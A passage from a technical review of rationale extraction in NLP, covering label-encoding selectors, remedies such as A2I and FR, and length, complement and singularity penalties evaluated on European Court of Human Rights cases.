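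*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that EVAL-X can miss selections that encode the predicted label. The selection method chose tokens using only the predicted label and a ratio of how likely each token is under each label. With ten tokens per film review, EVAL-X recovered the prediction 83.7% of the time, above the cutoff below which it detects a code. Words typical of a label help EVAL-X predict that label even when they played no part in the classifier's decision, whereas it can detect a code made of meaningless pixels because they are useless without the code.

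Zheng and colleagues conclude that people must understand the selector before they can accept its selections as explanations. They tested whether people can, using a REINFORCE model and a HardKuma model trained on film review sentences with five grades of sentiment. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "slice" for "piece", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in about 23% of these cases for REINFORCE and 34% for HardKuma. With HardKuma, over 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, about the same as guessing.

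These results show that the selectors are unpredictable, but not that they send codes. The HardKuma figure may also overstate the changes, because Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected if its mask value was even slightly above zero.

### A test for encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that covers all these cases. A rationale encodes the label if two probabilities differ:

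P(label | the selector chose these positions, and the text there reads "...")

P(label | the text at these positions reads "...")

Suppose half the reviews are positive and every review has a full stop at the same position. If the selector picks that full stop only in positive reviews, the probability that a review is positive is 100% given that the full stop was selected, but 50% given that the review contains it. The difference comes entirely from selection. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran also fits, because a review was more likely to be negative when the selector picked "disappointed" than when the review merely contained the word.

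The definition also covers a selector that displays real evidence but leaves out the words that make it relevant. Puli and colleagues asked the 2024 language model Llama 3 to classify artificial reviews and select all the words it had relied on. One review read "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence was changed to "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

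Suppose the two endings are equally common and each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative. Whenever the selector picks "hollow", the review is negative. But if a reader knows only that the second adjective is "hollow", there is a 50% chance that it describes the film and a 50% chance that the other adjective does, and the other adjective is negative half the time. The probability of a negative review is therefore 75%, and the selector's choice raises it by 25 percentage points to 100%.

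Removing text does not reveal this omission. Once "hollow" is gone, the remaining adjective describes the day, and nothing left in the review indicates the film's quality. Puli and colleagues prove for an equivalent example that such a rationale gets the best possible score on ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. By the same reasoning, a complement penalty would be at or near zero.

STRIPE-X, the test Puli and colleagues propose, starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for whatever the choice of words reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. When two labels are equally common, guessing scores −0.69 on average, and a lower score indicates encoding. Llama 3's selections scored −2.78. The test requires training additional networks to estimate the probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that poor estimates can lead to wrong conclusions.

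### How unrelated text becomes predictive

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu et al., 2025) traces these codes to how the predictor gets its training examples. The predictor learns how text relates to the label among the examples that a particular selector has passed on. Researchers had assumed that it learns how they relate in the data as a whole, but the two relationships can differ, because things that are independent in a population can be dependent in a selected sample.

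The table uses an example of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive and all containing a full stop, to show how an accidental preference early in training could grow into a code for the label.

| Reviews counted | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that contain a full stop | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Selector passes on the full stop, early in training | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Selector passes on the full stop, late in training | 475 | 25 | 95% |

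Because of the 60%, the predictor begins to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. Training then encourages the selector to choose full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the predictor's rule. Full stops were not correlated with sentiment in the original data. "Norvia" was a different problem, because the country's name did predict violations in the court data. Removing such correlations from a dataset would not prevent a selector from creating new ones.

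To support the argument, Liu and colleagues trained a selector on reviews of beer aroma, which average 144 tokens in the training set. They removed its accuracy objective and kept only the penalties for length and scatter, so it selected an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of one trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. The researchers infer that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned trivial patterns. That predictor also generalised poorly to validation reviews, which it had not trained on.

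The experiment shows that a predictor can easily fit labels to nearly meaningless text. It is weaker evidence that selection creates the correlation, because this selector had no incentive to treat positive and negative reviews differently. The predictor may have memorised fragments of the training reviews, which would also explain its poor performance on new reviews. The full-text predictor's 58% may understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because it had never trained on fragments.

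In a more direct experiment, reported in the FR paper, Liu and colleagues first trained a selector to signal the label by whether it selected the first token of a review. They then trained it jointly with a new predictor on reviews of how beer feels in the mouth. When the selector's initial signal was right 75.5% of the time, the finished model classified 87.6% of the test reviews correctly. But its rationales had an F1 score of only 8.8 out of 100 for overlap with the words people had marked, compared with 65.5 for the same design without the misleading start. F1 combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. The high accuracy on new reviews shows that a code can generalise, as one would expect if the selector recognises sentiment and the predictor only decodes its signal.

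### Training against an attacker

The 2025 paper's remedy adds a second selector, the attacker, which looks for text that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. The method is called A2I, for "attack to inspection and instruction". With two labels, each round of training works as follows:

1. The selector and the attacker each select part of the same review.
2. The selector and predictor learn from the selector's text in the usual way, with the correct label as the target.
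3. The predictor also learns from the attacker's text, but here its target is a probability of 0.5 for each label.
4. With the selector and predictor fixed, the attacker learns to choose text that the predictor will assign to the wrong label.

If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and flip the answer. Step 3 then corrects the predictor by training it towards a probability of 0.5 for each label. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a lone full stop, its loss is −0.5 × log 0.95 − 0.5 × log 0.05 = 1.52, compared with 0.69 for an answer of 0.5. As the predictor stops reacting to full stops, selecting them no longer helps the selector. A phrase such as "smells wonderful" is harder for the attacker to exploit because it is hard to find in a negative review.

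Some negative reviews do contain praise, however, and then the attacker may select real evidence. Suppose "smells wonderful" occurs in 600 positive and 200 negative reviews, and each selector finds it whenever it can. The predictor receives it 600 times with a target of 1 for "positive" and 200 times with a target of 0.5. Its loss is lowest at the average target:

(600 × 1 + 200 × 0.5) ÷ 800 = 0.875

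If the phrase were equally common in both kinds of review, the average would be 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the minimum as long as positive evidence is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Real evidence therefore survives, although the extra training makes the predictor less confident in it. A word like "Norvia" would also survive, because it is more common in cases with a violation. A2I targets correlations that the selector creates, not those already in the data.

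The researchers also measured how often the attacker flipped the prediction. It flipped an ordinary model's predictions at a very high rate, which is good evidence that such models rely on text that also occurs in reviews with the opposite label. After A2I training, the rate was around 50%. This is weaker evidence about what the model relies on, because training pushes the predictor towards an even split on the text that this attacker selects. A new attacker trained against the finished predictor would be a harder test.

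### Sharing an encoder

FR, short for "folded rationalization", prevents codes by changing the network's design. The selector and predictor normally have separate encoders, the parts of the network that convert words into numbers. In FR they share one encoder, and each has its own small output layer. The encoder processes the full text for the selector, then the selected text alone for the predictor. The predictor still uses only the selected text, so FR keeps the exclusion guarantee.

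The encoder also processes full reviews, so it should learn that a hyphen adds no information to the other words. Liu and colleagues prove that if a model fits the data perfectly, its predictor gives the same output for every rationale made up only of uninformative tokens, so it could not treat a hyphen as "negative" and a comma as "positive". They acknowledge that real models fall short of this ideal. In the experiment with the misleading first token, FR's F1 was 51.0, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary model and 67.0 for FR with a normal start.

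The 2025 paper compared the two remedies and also combined them. The table gives F1 scores for rationales containing about 10% of each text.

| Reviews | Ordinary model | With attacker | Shared encoder (FR) | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
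| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Adding the attacker improved F1 for both designs in every row, and also on the beer reviews when the models selected 20% or 30% of the text. It did not lower accuracy, which rose by about two to three points for the ordinary model on the three beer datasets at 10%. Neither remedy was consistently better. On beer aroma at 20%, for example, FR scored 69.4 and the ordinary model with an attacker scored 54.5.

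Each text result comes from a single random starting point. Liu and colleagues argue that so many consistent gains are unlikely to be luck, which is reasonable for the overall direction but not for differences as small as 57.1 against 57.3. The results also depend on the network, and all the figures in the table come from a small recurrent one. With BERT and the same 10% limit, FR's score on beer aroma was only 34.8, or 40.5 with the attacker.

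F1 measures plausibility, so it is only indirect evidence that the selector has stopped encoding the label in its choice of text. A model that selects lone punctuation marks will score badly, but the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues could score well because it selects words that a person might mark. Neither FR nor A2I clearly prevents this disguise, because FR's proof concerns uninformative tokens and A2I allows the predictor to keep using words that appear more often with one label.

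### Slowing the predictor or changing the objective

Researchers have also tried to prevent codes by giving the selector and predictor different learning rates, which set how far each training step changes a network. The selector's choices are nearly random at the start of training, and a predictor that learns quickly can fit them before the selector finds better ones. The FR paper tested several combinations of learning rates on an ordinary model. Rationales usually matched human markings better when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, and they matched best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. DR, a method from 2023, is based on unequal learning rates.

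This is simple because it needs no additional network. It makes an accidental code less likely to develop, but unlike A2I, it has no term that penalises an existing code. The FR paper adds that finding suitable rates takes a lot of manual work, especially in models with more than two parts.

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) questions the objective itself, maximum mutual information (MMI), which favours the text that is most informative about the label. In practice, this objective rewards the selector when the predictor is accurate. The paper reports diminishing returns from this reward. A simple calculation shows how they can arise. If the first few words of a rationale raise the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.90, the loss falls by 0.59. If the remaining evidence then raises it to 0.99, the loss falls by only another 0.10, so training does little to make the selector include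 that evidence.

The paper proposes selecting the parts of the input that the network can use. A trained network's weights respond strongly to some patterns and hardly at all to others. The method judges a selection by the size of the numbers in the network's final layer, because text the network can use is expected to produce larger ones. This removes the selector's direct reward for helping the predictor guess the label, and so removes some of the incentive to develop a code. But text that a network can use need not be good evidence. If the predictor has learned to react to full stops, a full stop might produce large numbers too.

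### Unfaithful, or faithful to a bad model

Whether the lone full stop is a faithful rationale depends on which decision it should explain. It explains the predictor's decision perfectly. If the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 whenever a full stop is present and 0.05 otherwise, sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is 0.90, both excellent scores.

The rationale doesn't explain how the whole model got from the review to the label because, as with "disappointed" in the Iran example, words outside the rationale controlled the selection. Puli and colleagues therefore consider encoding rationales unfaithful to the process that produces them.

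The 2025 paper instead examines whether a rationale that is faithful to the model's prediction is also faithful to the dataset. That question suits researchers who want to learn what makes a beer review positive, and the full stop clearly fails their test. But "faithful to a bad model" is too generous a description for someone who wants to understand the model. The model with the misleading first token classified well, but its rationales were useless because they left out the part of the model that did the classifying. A user who asks why a document received its label should count such a rationale as unfaithful.

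One can check whether the selector encodes the label in its choice of words by editing the unselected text and running the selector again. The earlier test for leaks between paragraphs would miss such a code because it keeps the mask fixed. A changed prediction does not prove that there is a code, since the edit can introduce new evidence that the selector should pass on. But if the words originally selected are still in the document and the label changes, those words were not the whole reason for the original label.

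## Penalties on length, continuity and omitted evidence

Most earlier work on penalties for rationales concerned single words and short phrases. Chalkidis and colleagues studied whether the same penalties help a model select whole paragraphs from human rights cases. They tested penalties on rationale length, on scattered selections and on evidence left in the unselected text. They also proposed a penalty that compares the rationale with a random selection.

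### The cases and the reference rationales

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as Article 3, which prohibits torture. The court rules on each alleged violation. Its judgments set out the facts of the case in numbered paragraphs, in chronological order.

The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Deep Neural Networks for Information Mining from Legal Texts* (Chalkidis, 2021), explains the choice of paragraphs over single words. Chalkidis had first trained a network to predict whether the court found a violation, then inspected its attention weights for a case in which police officers had beaten the applicant for several hours. The network gave high weights to words such as "concussion" and "bruises", but also to the place name "Kharkiv" and to an opening paragraph that seemed irrelevant.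 He concluded that highlighted words are of little practical use to a lawyer with a long and complex case. Namazov and colleagues also had practical difficulties with short rationales. Their guidelines for lawyers had to explain when a reader may search the surrounding text for a sentence's missing subject.

The thesis also describes a change of task, with a new classifier that predicts which articles the applicants alleged were violated, regardless of what the court later decided. Legal experts advised that the facts are enough to predict the allegations, whereas a ruling depends heavily on earlier case law and on how the judges interpret the facts. The classifier computes a separate probability for each of 40 articles, and applicants allege violations of fewer than two on average.

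The dataset contains 11,000 cases: 9,000 for training, 1,000 development cases for choosing settings, and the 1,000 most recent for testing. The average case has 25 paragraphs and the longest has 259. The network reads at most 50 paragraphs of 256 words each, so it misses part of the longest cases.

Chalkidis and colleagues compared the model's selections with two kinds of reference rationale. When judges assess an allegation, they often refer back to the facts with a phrase like "See paragraphs 2 and 4", and software collected the paragraphs they mentioned as silver rationales. For the gold rationales, a legal expert read 50 test cases and marked the paragraphs that clearly indicate an allegation. These cases concern only Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6, which cover the right to life, the prohibition of torture, and the rights to liberty and a fair trial. Applying these articles depends more on the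 facts than applying other articles does. The silver rationales usually contain fewer paragraphs than the gold ones. They also include some that support no allegation, such as a statement that a national court rejected the applicant's claims.

The expert also tried to work out the allegations from the facts and scored a micro-F1 of 92.3 out of 100. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all articles before combining false alarms and missed allegations, so common articles count for more. The researchers' best model scored 87.6 on the same cases. Some of the expert's supposed errors were claims the applicants could have made but did not. He suggested that lawyers advise clients to leave out claims they cannot prove, so the labels partly reflect legal tactics.

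R-precision measures agreement with a reference rationale. The researchers rank the selected paragraphs by the selector's confidence, take as many from the top as the reference contains, and calculate the percentage of these that are also in the reference. If the expert marked six paragraphs and four of the model's top six are among them, R-precision is 67%.

### Length and continuity

The length penalty compares the share of selected paragraphs with a target:

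length penalty = |target − selected paragraphs ÷ all paragraphs|

Chalkidis and colleagues set the target to 0.3, roughly the share of paragraphs in the silver rationales. Suppose a case has ten paragraphs and the mask is 0110001010. The mask selects four of them, so the penalty is |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.1. Selecting two would give the same penalty, because rationales that are too short are also penalised. The penalty depends only on how many paragraphs are selected, not on which ones. When a mask is too long, it pushes all the mask values down equally, and only the classification loss can favour a paragraph about a beating over one about the applicant's date of birth.

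The continuity penalty counts how often the mask switches between selected and unselected paragraphs:

continuity penalty = number of switches ÷ (number of paragraphs − 1)

The mask 0110001010 switches between 0 and 1 six times in nine steps, so its continuity penalty is 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67. Selecting four neighbouring paragraphs, as in 0111100000, would reduce the penalty to 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22. Lei and colleagues used this kind of penalty because isolated words are hard to read. Chalkidis and colleagues expected no benefit from it here, since each paragraph of facts is coherent on its own. In a chronological account, the paragraphs that support one allegation may also be far apart.

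They tuned the penalty weights one at a time on the development cases, starting with length. The table gives averages over five training runs, each followed by its standard deviation. R-precision is measured against silver rationales.

| Length weight | Continuity weight | Paragraphs selected | Micro-F1 | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.3% ± 19.3 | 73.3 ± 0.9 | 35.1 ± 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 30.3% ± 2.7 | 72.9 ± 0.4 | 36.8 ± 8.8 |
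| 0.1 | 0 | 31.7% ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 39.0 ± 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37.6% ± 7.5 | 71.3 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 35.7% ± 5.6 | 71.1 ± 1.7 | 38.7 ± 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 31.3% ± 2.5 | 73.2 ± 0.8 | 34.1 ± 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.4% ± 20.6 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 23.9 ± 1.6 |

Without a length penalty, the selector kept almost everything. A weight of 0.01 was enough to reduce the selection to the target length. Weights of 0.5 and 1.0 lowered micro-F1 by about two points and moved the average length further from the target. The researchers chose 0.1.

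The best continuity weight was 0, so the paper drops that penalty. (The sentence reporting this ends in "0." followed by footnote number 9, which is easy to misread as 0.9.) The evidence of harm is clear only at a weight of 0.1, where R-precision fell by 15 points and the amount of selected text varied greatly between runs.

The ten-paragraph example suggests a reason. With both weights at 0.1, the mask 0110001010, which selects four scattered paragraphs, has a total penalty of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.077. Selecting all ten paragraphs gives a lower penalty, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.070, because a mask with no switches has no continuity penalty. Selecting a single block of three paragraphs at the start would reduce the penalty to 0.011, but would miss any evidence later in the case.

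### Three forms of the complement penalty

A rationale can have the right length and still leave out strong evidence. The complement penalty is meant to prevent this. Chalkidis and colleagues compared three formulas for it, referred to here as the loss form, the probability form and the cosine form.

The loss form comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*:

loss form = max(0, rationale loss − complement loss + h)

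The penalty is zero when the classification loss for the complement exceeds the loss for the rationale by at least a margin h. Suppose the applicant alleged a violation of Article 5, and the classifier gives that article a probability of 0.80 from the rationale and 0.50 from the complement. The losses are 0.22 and 0.69. With h = 0.60, the penalty is 0.22 − 0.69 + 0.60 = 0.13.

Choosing a suitable margin for 40 articles at once is difficult. The loss has no upper limit, so lowering the probability of a single alleged article from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss, which could satisfy the margin regardless of the other articles. Some articles are also much harder to predict than others. A network that used all the paragraphs had an F1 of 85.9 for Article 3 but only 29.2 for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, although both had about 1,700 training cases. The researchers attribute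 the low score to the procedural technicalities involved in many Article 13 claims.

The probability form is the average, over all articles, of these terms:

alleged article: p(complement) − p(rationale) + h

any other article: p(rationale) − p(complement) + h

A margin of 0.2 now means the same for every article. However, the printed formula omits the cut-off at zero. Without it, h would only add a constant to the loss and have no effect on training. The researchers describe h as a setting to tune, so their software probably kept the cut-off.

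The term for articles that nobody alleged is a more serious weakness. If the rationale contains all the evidence, the complement contains only facts like the applicant's place of birth and should give every article a low probability. But the term is lowest when the complement gives an unalleged article a higher probability than the rationale does, so the formula rewards a model that wrongly predicts torture from the complement. On average, more than 38 of the 40 terms are for unalleged articles.

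The cosine form compares the network's internal summaries of the two texts:

cosine form = |cos(summary of rationale, summary of complement)|

The network summarises a set of paragraphs by keeping the largest number at each position across their encodings. The cosine of two summaries is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the summaries (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), it is 1 ÷ (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.14. This form of the penalty needs no margin, but it ignores the labels. The summaries could differ because one text is full of dates and the other of place names, even if both contain evidence of the same violation.

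### Comparing the rationale with a random selection

A rationale can be better than its complement and still be a poor choice. Chalkidis and colleagues give the example of a case with evidence for three articles, where the mask covers the evidence for only two. The rationale may still be better than its complement, but a mask covering the evidence for all three would be better.

Their new penalty, singularity, replaces the complement with a random selection. Each time the model trains on a case, the software draws a random mask with as many paragraphs as the length target allows. The penalty is

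singularity = γ × (any form above, with the random selection in place of the complement)

γ = 1 − cos(mask, random mask)

The factor γ (gamma) is large when the rationale mask and the random mask have little in common. The rationale mask 0110001010 and the random mask 0100100001 share one paragraph, so their cosine is 1 ÷ √(4 × 3) = 0.29 and γ is 0.71. The random mask 0110001000 shares three paragraphs with the rationale, so the cosine is 0.87 and γ is 0.13. The penalty is therefore small when the model fails to beat a random selection nearly identical to its own.

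Singularity also makes the comparison fairer because the random selection is about as long as the rationale, whereas a complement usually contains about 70% of the case. The penalty therefore depends more on which paragraphs the selector chose than on how many.

But random selections are easy to outperform. A case with 25 paragraphs has 480,700 possible selections of seven paragraphs, and most of them probably miss much of the evidence. A mask that covers two of the three articles would also outperform most of them, so singularity doesn't reliably solve the problem in the researchers' example.

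On the development cases, the best formula for the complement penalty was the worst for singularity, and vice versa. The table gives R-precision for silver rationales, which was 39.0 ± 4.9 with the length penalty alone.

| Formula | Used as complement penalty | Used in singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss form | 38.4 ± 5.9 | 39.0 ± 3.9 |
| Probability form | 32.6 ± 2.6 | 42.6 ± 3.8 |
| Cosine form | 41.2 ± 2.1 | 35.5 ± 2.6 |

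The researchers suspect that the cosine form is too harsh in singularity, because it requires the summaries of the rationale and a random selection to differ even when the two overlap. This would not explain why the probability form did so much better there. The reversals are large compared with the variation between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

For the final test, the researchers used the cosine form as their complement penalty and the probability form in singularity. They chose these forms by measuring agreement with the silver rationales, which had also supplied the length target. The models' design therefore depended on reference rationales, even though the models never trained on them.

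### Results on the test cases

Chalkidis and colleagues trained each version five times. They also trained a supervised version, whose penalty is the average difference between the model's mask and the silver mask. The first table gives micro-F1 on the 1,000 test cases.

| Training | Full text | Rationale alone | Complement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 73.7 ± 0.6 | – | – |
| Length penalty | 73.1 ± 0.6 | 69.5 ± 2.4 | 58.8 ± 1.5 |
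| Length + complement (loss form) | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 68.1 ± 4.4 | 59.0 ± 1.5 |
| Length + complement (cosine form) | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 69.8 ± 0.8 | 59.6 ± 2.7 |
| Length + singularity | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 55.9 ± 2.8 |
| Silver supervision | 73.1 ± 0.5 | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 56.7 ± 6.6 |

All the models with selection classified the full text about as well as the network without selection. Their scores fell by 2.3 to 4.7 points when they had only the rationale. The text left out of the rationales was still informative, with scores of 56 to 60 compared with 30.8 for random guessing.

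The researchers computed the faithfulness scores from the classifier's probabilities for the articles that the applicants alleged, even when the classifier failed to predict them. The last column is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, calculated from their figures.

| Training | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | 0.063 | 0.181 | 0.118 |
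| Length + complement (loss form) | 0.069 | 0.171 | 0.102 |
| Length + complement (cosine form) | 0.043 | 0.156 | 0.113 |
| Length + singularity | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| Silver supervision | 0.053 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

The difference is useful because the probability for the full text cancels out:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(rationale) − p(complement)

Both forms of the complement penalty left this gap slightly narrower than the length penalty alone did, although the complement penalty is supposed to widen it. The loss form made both scores worse, while the cosine form improved sufficiency but worsened comprehensiveness. Singularity improved both scores and did better than supervision with silver rationales.

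Agreement with the reference rationales follows a similar pattern. The gold columns cover the expert's 50 cases, and the silver column covers the whole test set.

| Selection | Gold R-precision | Gold F1 | Silver R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 35.1 ± 1.7 | 30.2 ± 2.2 | 30.7 ± 0.7 |
| Length penalty | 51.9 ± 5.7 | 45.7 ± 5.4 | 39.0 ± 3.9 |
| Length + complement (loss form) | 48.9 ± 6.5 | 44.5 ± 6.8 | 39.1 ± 5.6 |
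| Length + complement (cosine form) | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 45.8 ± 3.3 | 42.7 ± 1.8 |
| Length + singularity | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 48.3 ± 1.2 | 43.3 ± 2.3 |
| Silver supervision | 51.4 ± 6.7 | 46.8 ± 0.5 | – |

Every trained model agreed with the expert much more than random selection did. The model with only a length penalty gained 16.8 points of gold R-precision over random paragraphs, and singularity raised the gain to 18.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from training the selector to support the classification rather than from the additional penalties.

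Chalkidis and colleagues observe that the methods rank in the same order on the 50 shared cases whether they are scored against silver or gold rationales. They suggest that researchers could use silver rationales, which need no expert, to rank future systems. Because the differences between the methods are so small, the matching order supports this only weakly.

### How much could be chance

The paper reports no spread for sufficiency or comprehensiveness, so a reader cannot tell whether a fall from 0.063 to 0.040 exceeds the normal variation between runs. It does report spreads for the rationale and complement micro-F1 scores, which come from the same shortened inputs. The difference between two five-run averages with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ has a standard error of √(s₁² ÷ 5 + s₂² ÷ 5). The table applies this formula to singularity and the length penalty alone.

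| Measure | Improvement with singularity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 from the rationale (higher is better) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Micro-F1 from the complement (lower is better) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Gold R-precision | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Silver R-precision, all test cases | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Two of the improvements are about twice their standard error, which is suggestive with so few runs, and the other two are smaller than their standard error. There is thus moderate evidence that singularity leaves less useful information in the complement, and hardly any that it brings the rationales closer to the expert's. Its 2.2-point advantage over silver supervision in gold R-precision has a standard error of 3.2, so it could also easily be chance.

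Singularity may have made training more consistent. The standard deviation of gold R-precision was 2.3 with it and 5.7 without it, and that of micro-F1 from the rationale was 0.8 with it and 2.4 without it. Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but consistency would be valuable to a developer who can train the model only once.

### Why the complement penalty may have failed

The complete training loss offers a possible explanation for the poor results of the loss form. When Chalkidis and colleagues use a complement penalty, they also add the complement's own classification loss, with the same weight. Without this term, the network would have no incentive to classify complements well, and it could satisfy the penalty simply by being bad at them. But while the margin is unmet, the two terms add up to

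(rationale loss − complement loss + h) + complement loss = rationale loss + h

The complement has dropped out, so training does not favour moving evidence from it into the rationale. Once the margin is met, the penalty is zero and only the complement's classification loss remains, which trains the network to predict better from the complement. If the software minimised the loss as printed, this penalty could not have its intended effect, and a slight fall in comprehensiveness is unsurprising. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* avoids the problem by giving opposing objectives to the selector and the network that reads the complement.

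The cosine form does not cancel in this way, but its weight was only 0.001 and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so it never added more than 0.001 to the loss. In the ten-paragraph example, the length penalty adds ten times that for one surplus paragraph. Neither version of the complement penalty constrained the selector much, so the results are weak evidence against complement penalties in general.

### What singularity may have changed instead

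The singularity penalty optimises the same kind of quantity that the faithfulness scores measure. For an alleged article, its probability form rewards a high p(rationale) and a low probability from the competing selection. When the competing selection is the rationale's complement, the difference between these probabilities equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. A random selection gives only a similar quantity, but the scores were still likely to improve somewhat, whether or not the rationales became better explanations.

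The training loss for singularity also includes the classification loss on the random selections. The network therefore trains on random subsets of a case's paragraphs as well as its own selections, while a network with only a length penalty trains only on its own selections. This extra training could improve sufficiency by making the network better at classifying short inputs, even if the selected paragraphs were no better.

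This explanation does not fit comprehensiveness as well. Training on fragments lowered comprehensiveness for random search in the experiments by Hase and colleagues, but comprehensiveness rose here. Training a model on random selections without the singularity penalty could separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such model. It also does not report sufficiency and comprehensiveness for random paragraphs. Each row of the results describes a different classifier, so the limits of the scores may also differ between rows.

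Information also leaks between paragraphs, because the network masks encodings that already contain traces of other paragraphs. The paper's notation suggests that the researchers also masked encodings, instead of deleting text, when they computed the scores. If so, the rationale's encodings include information from text outside it, which makes sufficiency look better than it is, and the complement's encodings retain traces of the rationale, which makes comprehensiveness look worse. Training might satisfy a penalty by moving more information into the encodings of paragraphs that the selector already tends to choose, which would improve the scores without changing the displayed rationale.

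Separate encoders for the selector and the predictor would not fix the leakage as long as the predictor's encoder still reads the whole case. Rerunning the existing models with the unselected paragraphs deleted would show how much the leakage affects the scores.

No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison. Brinner and Zarrieß cited it in 2025 as an example of selecting complete paragraphs, and Namazov and colleagues returned to human rights cases in 2026 with post-hoc methods. So the ranking of the penalties still rests on one dataset and five runs of each model.

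### Evidence the best model missed

Chalkidis and colleagues also compared their best model's selections with the expert's in individual cases. In *Knezevic v. Croatia*, the expert considered 10 of the 15 paragraphs relevant, but the model selected only five because it had learned to select about 30% of every case. Even a perfect choice of five would have covered only half of the relevant ones. A fixed target that suits the average case causes errors when a case has unusually much or little evidence.

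In *K.I. v. Russia*, four paragraphs describe how the authorities repeatedly extended the applicant's detention. The model selected only paragraphs about ill-treatment and failed to predict the allegation under Article 5, the right to liberty. The researchers had designed singularity to discourage such rationales, which cover one article's evidence and omit another's.

In other mistakes, the model misinterpreted the facts. In *Kaimova and Others v. Russia*, two paragraphs show that the authorities neglected a serious risk to the applicant's health, but the model selected a paragraph in which they supplied medication. In *Brajovic and Others v. Montenegro*, the first trial, in paragraph 8, and the later ones, in paragraphs 20 to 22, together show how long the proceedings lasted, but the model mostly selected paragraphs that mention higher courts.

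The researchers infer that references to medical treatment or appeals easily mislead the model. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model relied on the paragraphs it selected. Because information leaks between paragraphs, the model could also have used the right facts while selecting paragraphs that don't contain them.

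## What short rationales cost in accuracy

When Chalkidis and colleagues limited rationales to about 30% of a human rights case, classifying from the rationale alone lowered F1 by roughly three points. On other datasets the drop ranges from almost nothing to more than ten points. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the omitted text contained evidence. The rest occurs because the selector picks the wrong text or the predictor learns poorly from the rationale.

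### The limit on what selected text can contain

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, describe the relation between the label Y, the full text X and the rationale Z as a chain, Y ↔ X ↔ Z. The selector reads only the text, so the rationale can depend on the label only through the text. It follows that

I(Z, Y) ≤ I(X, Y)

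where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible predictor for the rationale therefore cannot be more accurate than the best possible predictor for the full text, because the latter could always run the selector itself and ignore everything else.

Omitting evidence lowers accuracy only if it would sometimes have changed the answer. If one phrase settles the verdict of a review, a short rationale costs nothing. Suppose instead that a court case contains five independent facts, each of which points to the correct outcome 70% of the time, and that both outcomes are equally common. The best strategy is to follow the majority of the available facts:

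| Facts in the rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |

A one-fact rationale lowers accuracy by almost 14 points if the selector picks the fact without regard to the others. But a selector that processes all five can choose a fact that agrees with the majority, and a predictor that uses this fact will be right 83.7% of the time. Since the fact itself is only 70% reliable, the extra accuracy comes from the selector encoding the label in its choice. Researchers should therefore check for such encoding if evidence is scattered and a very short rationale works without reducing accuracy.

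### Why measured accuracy can rise

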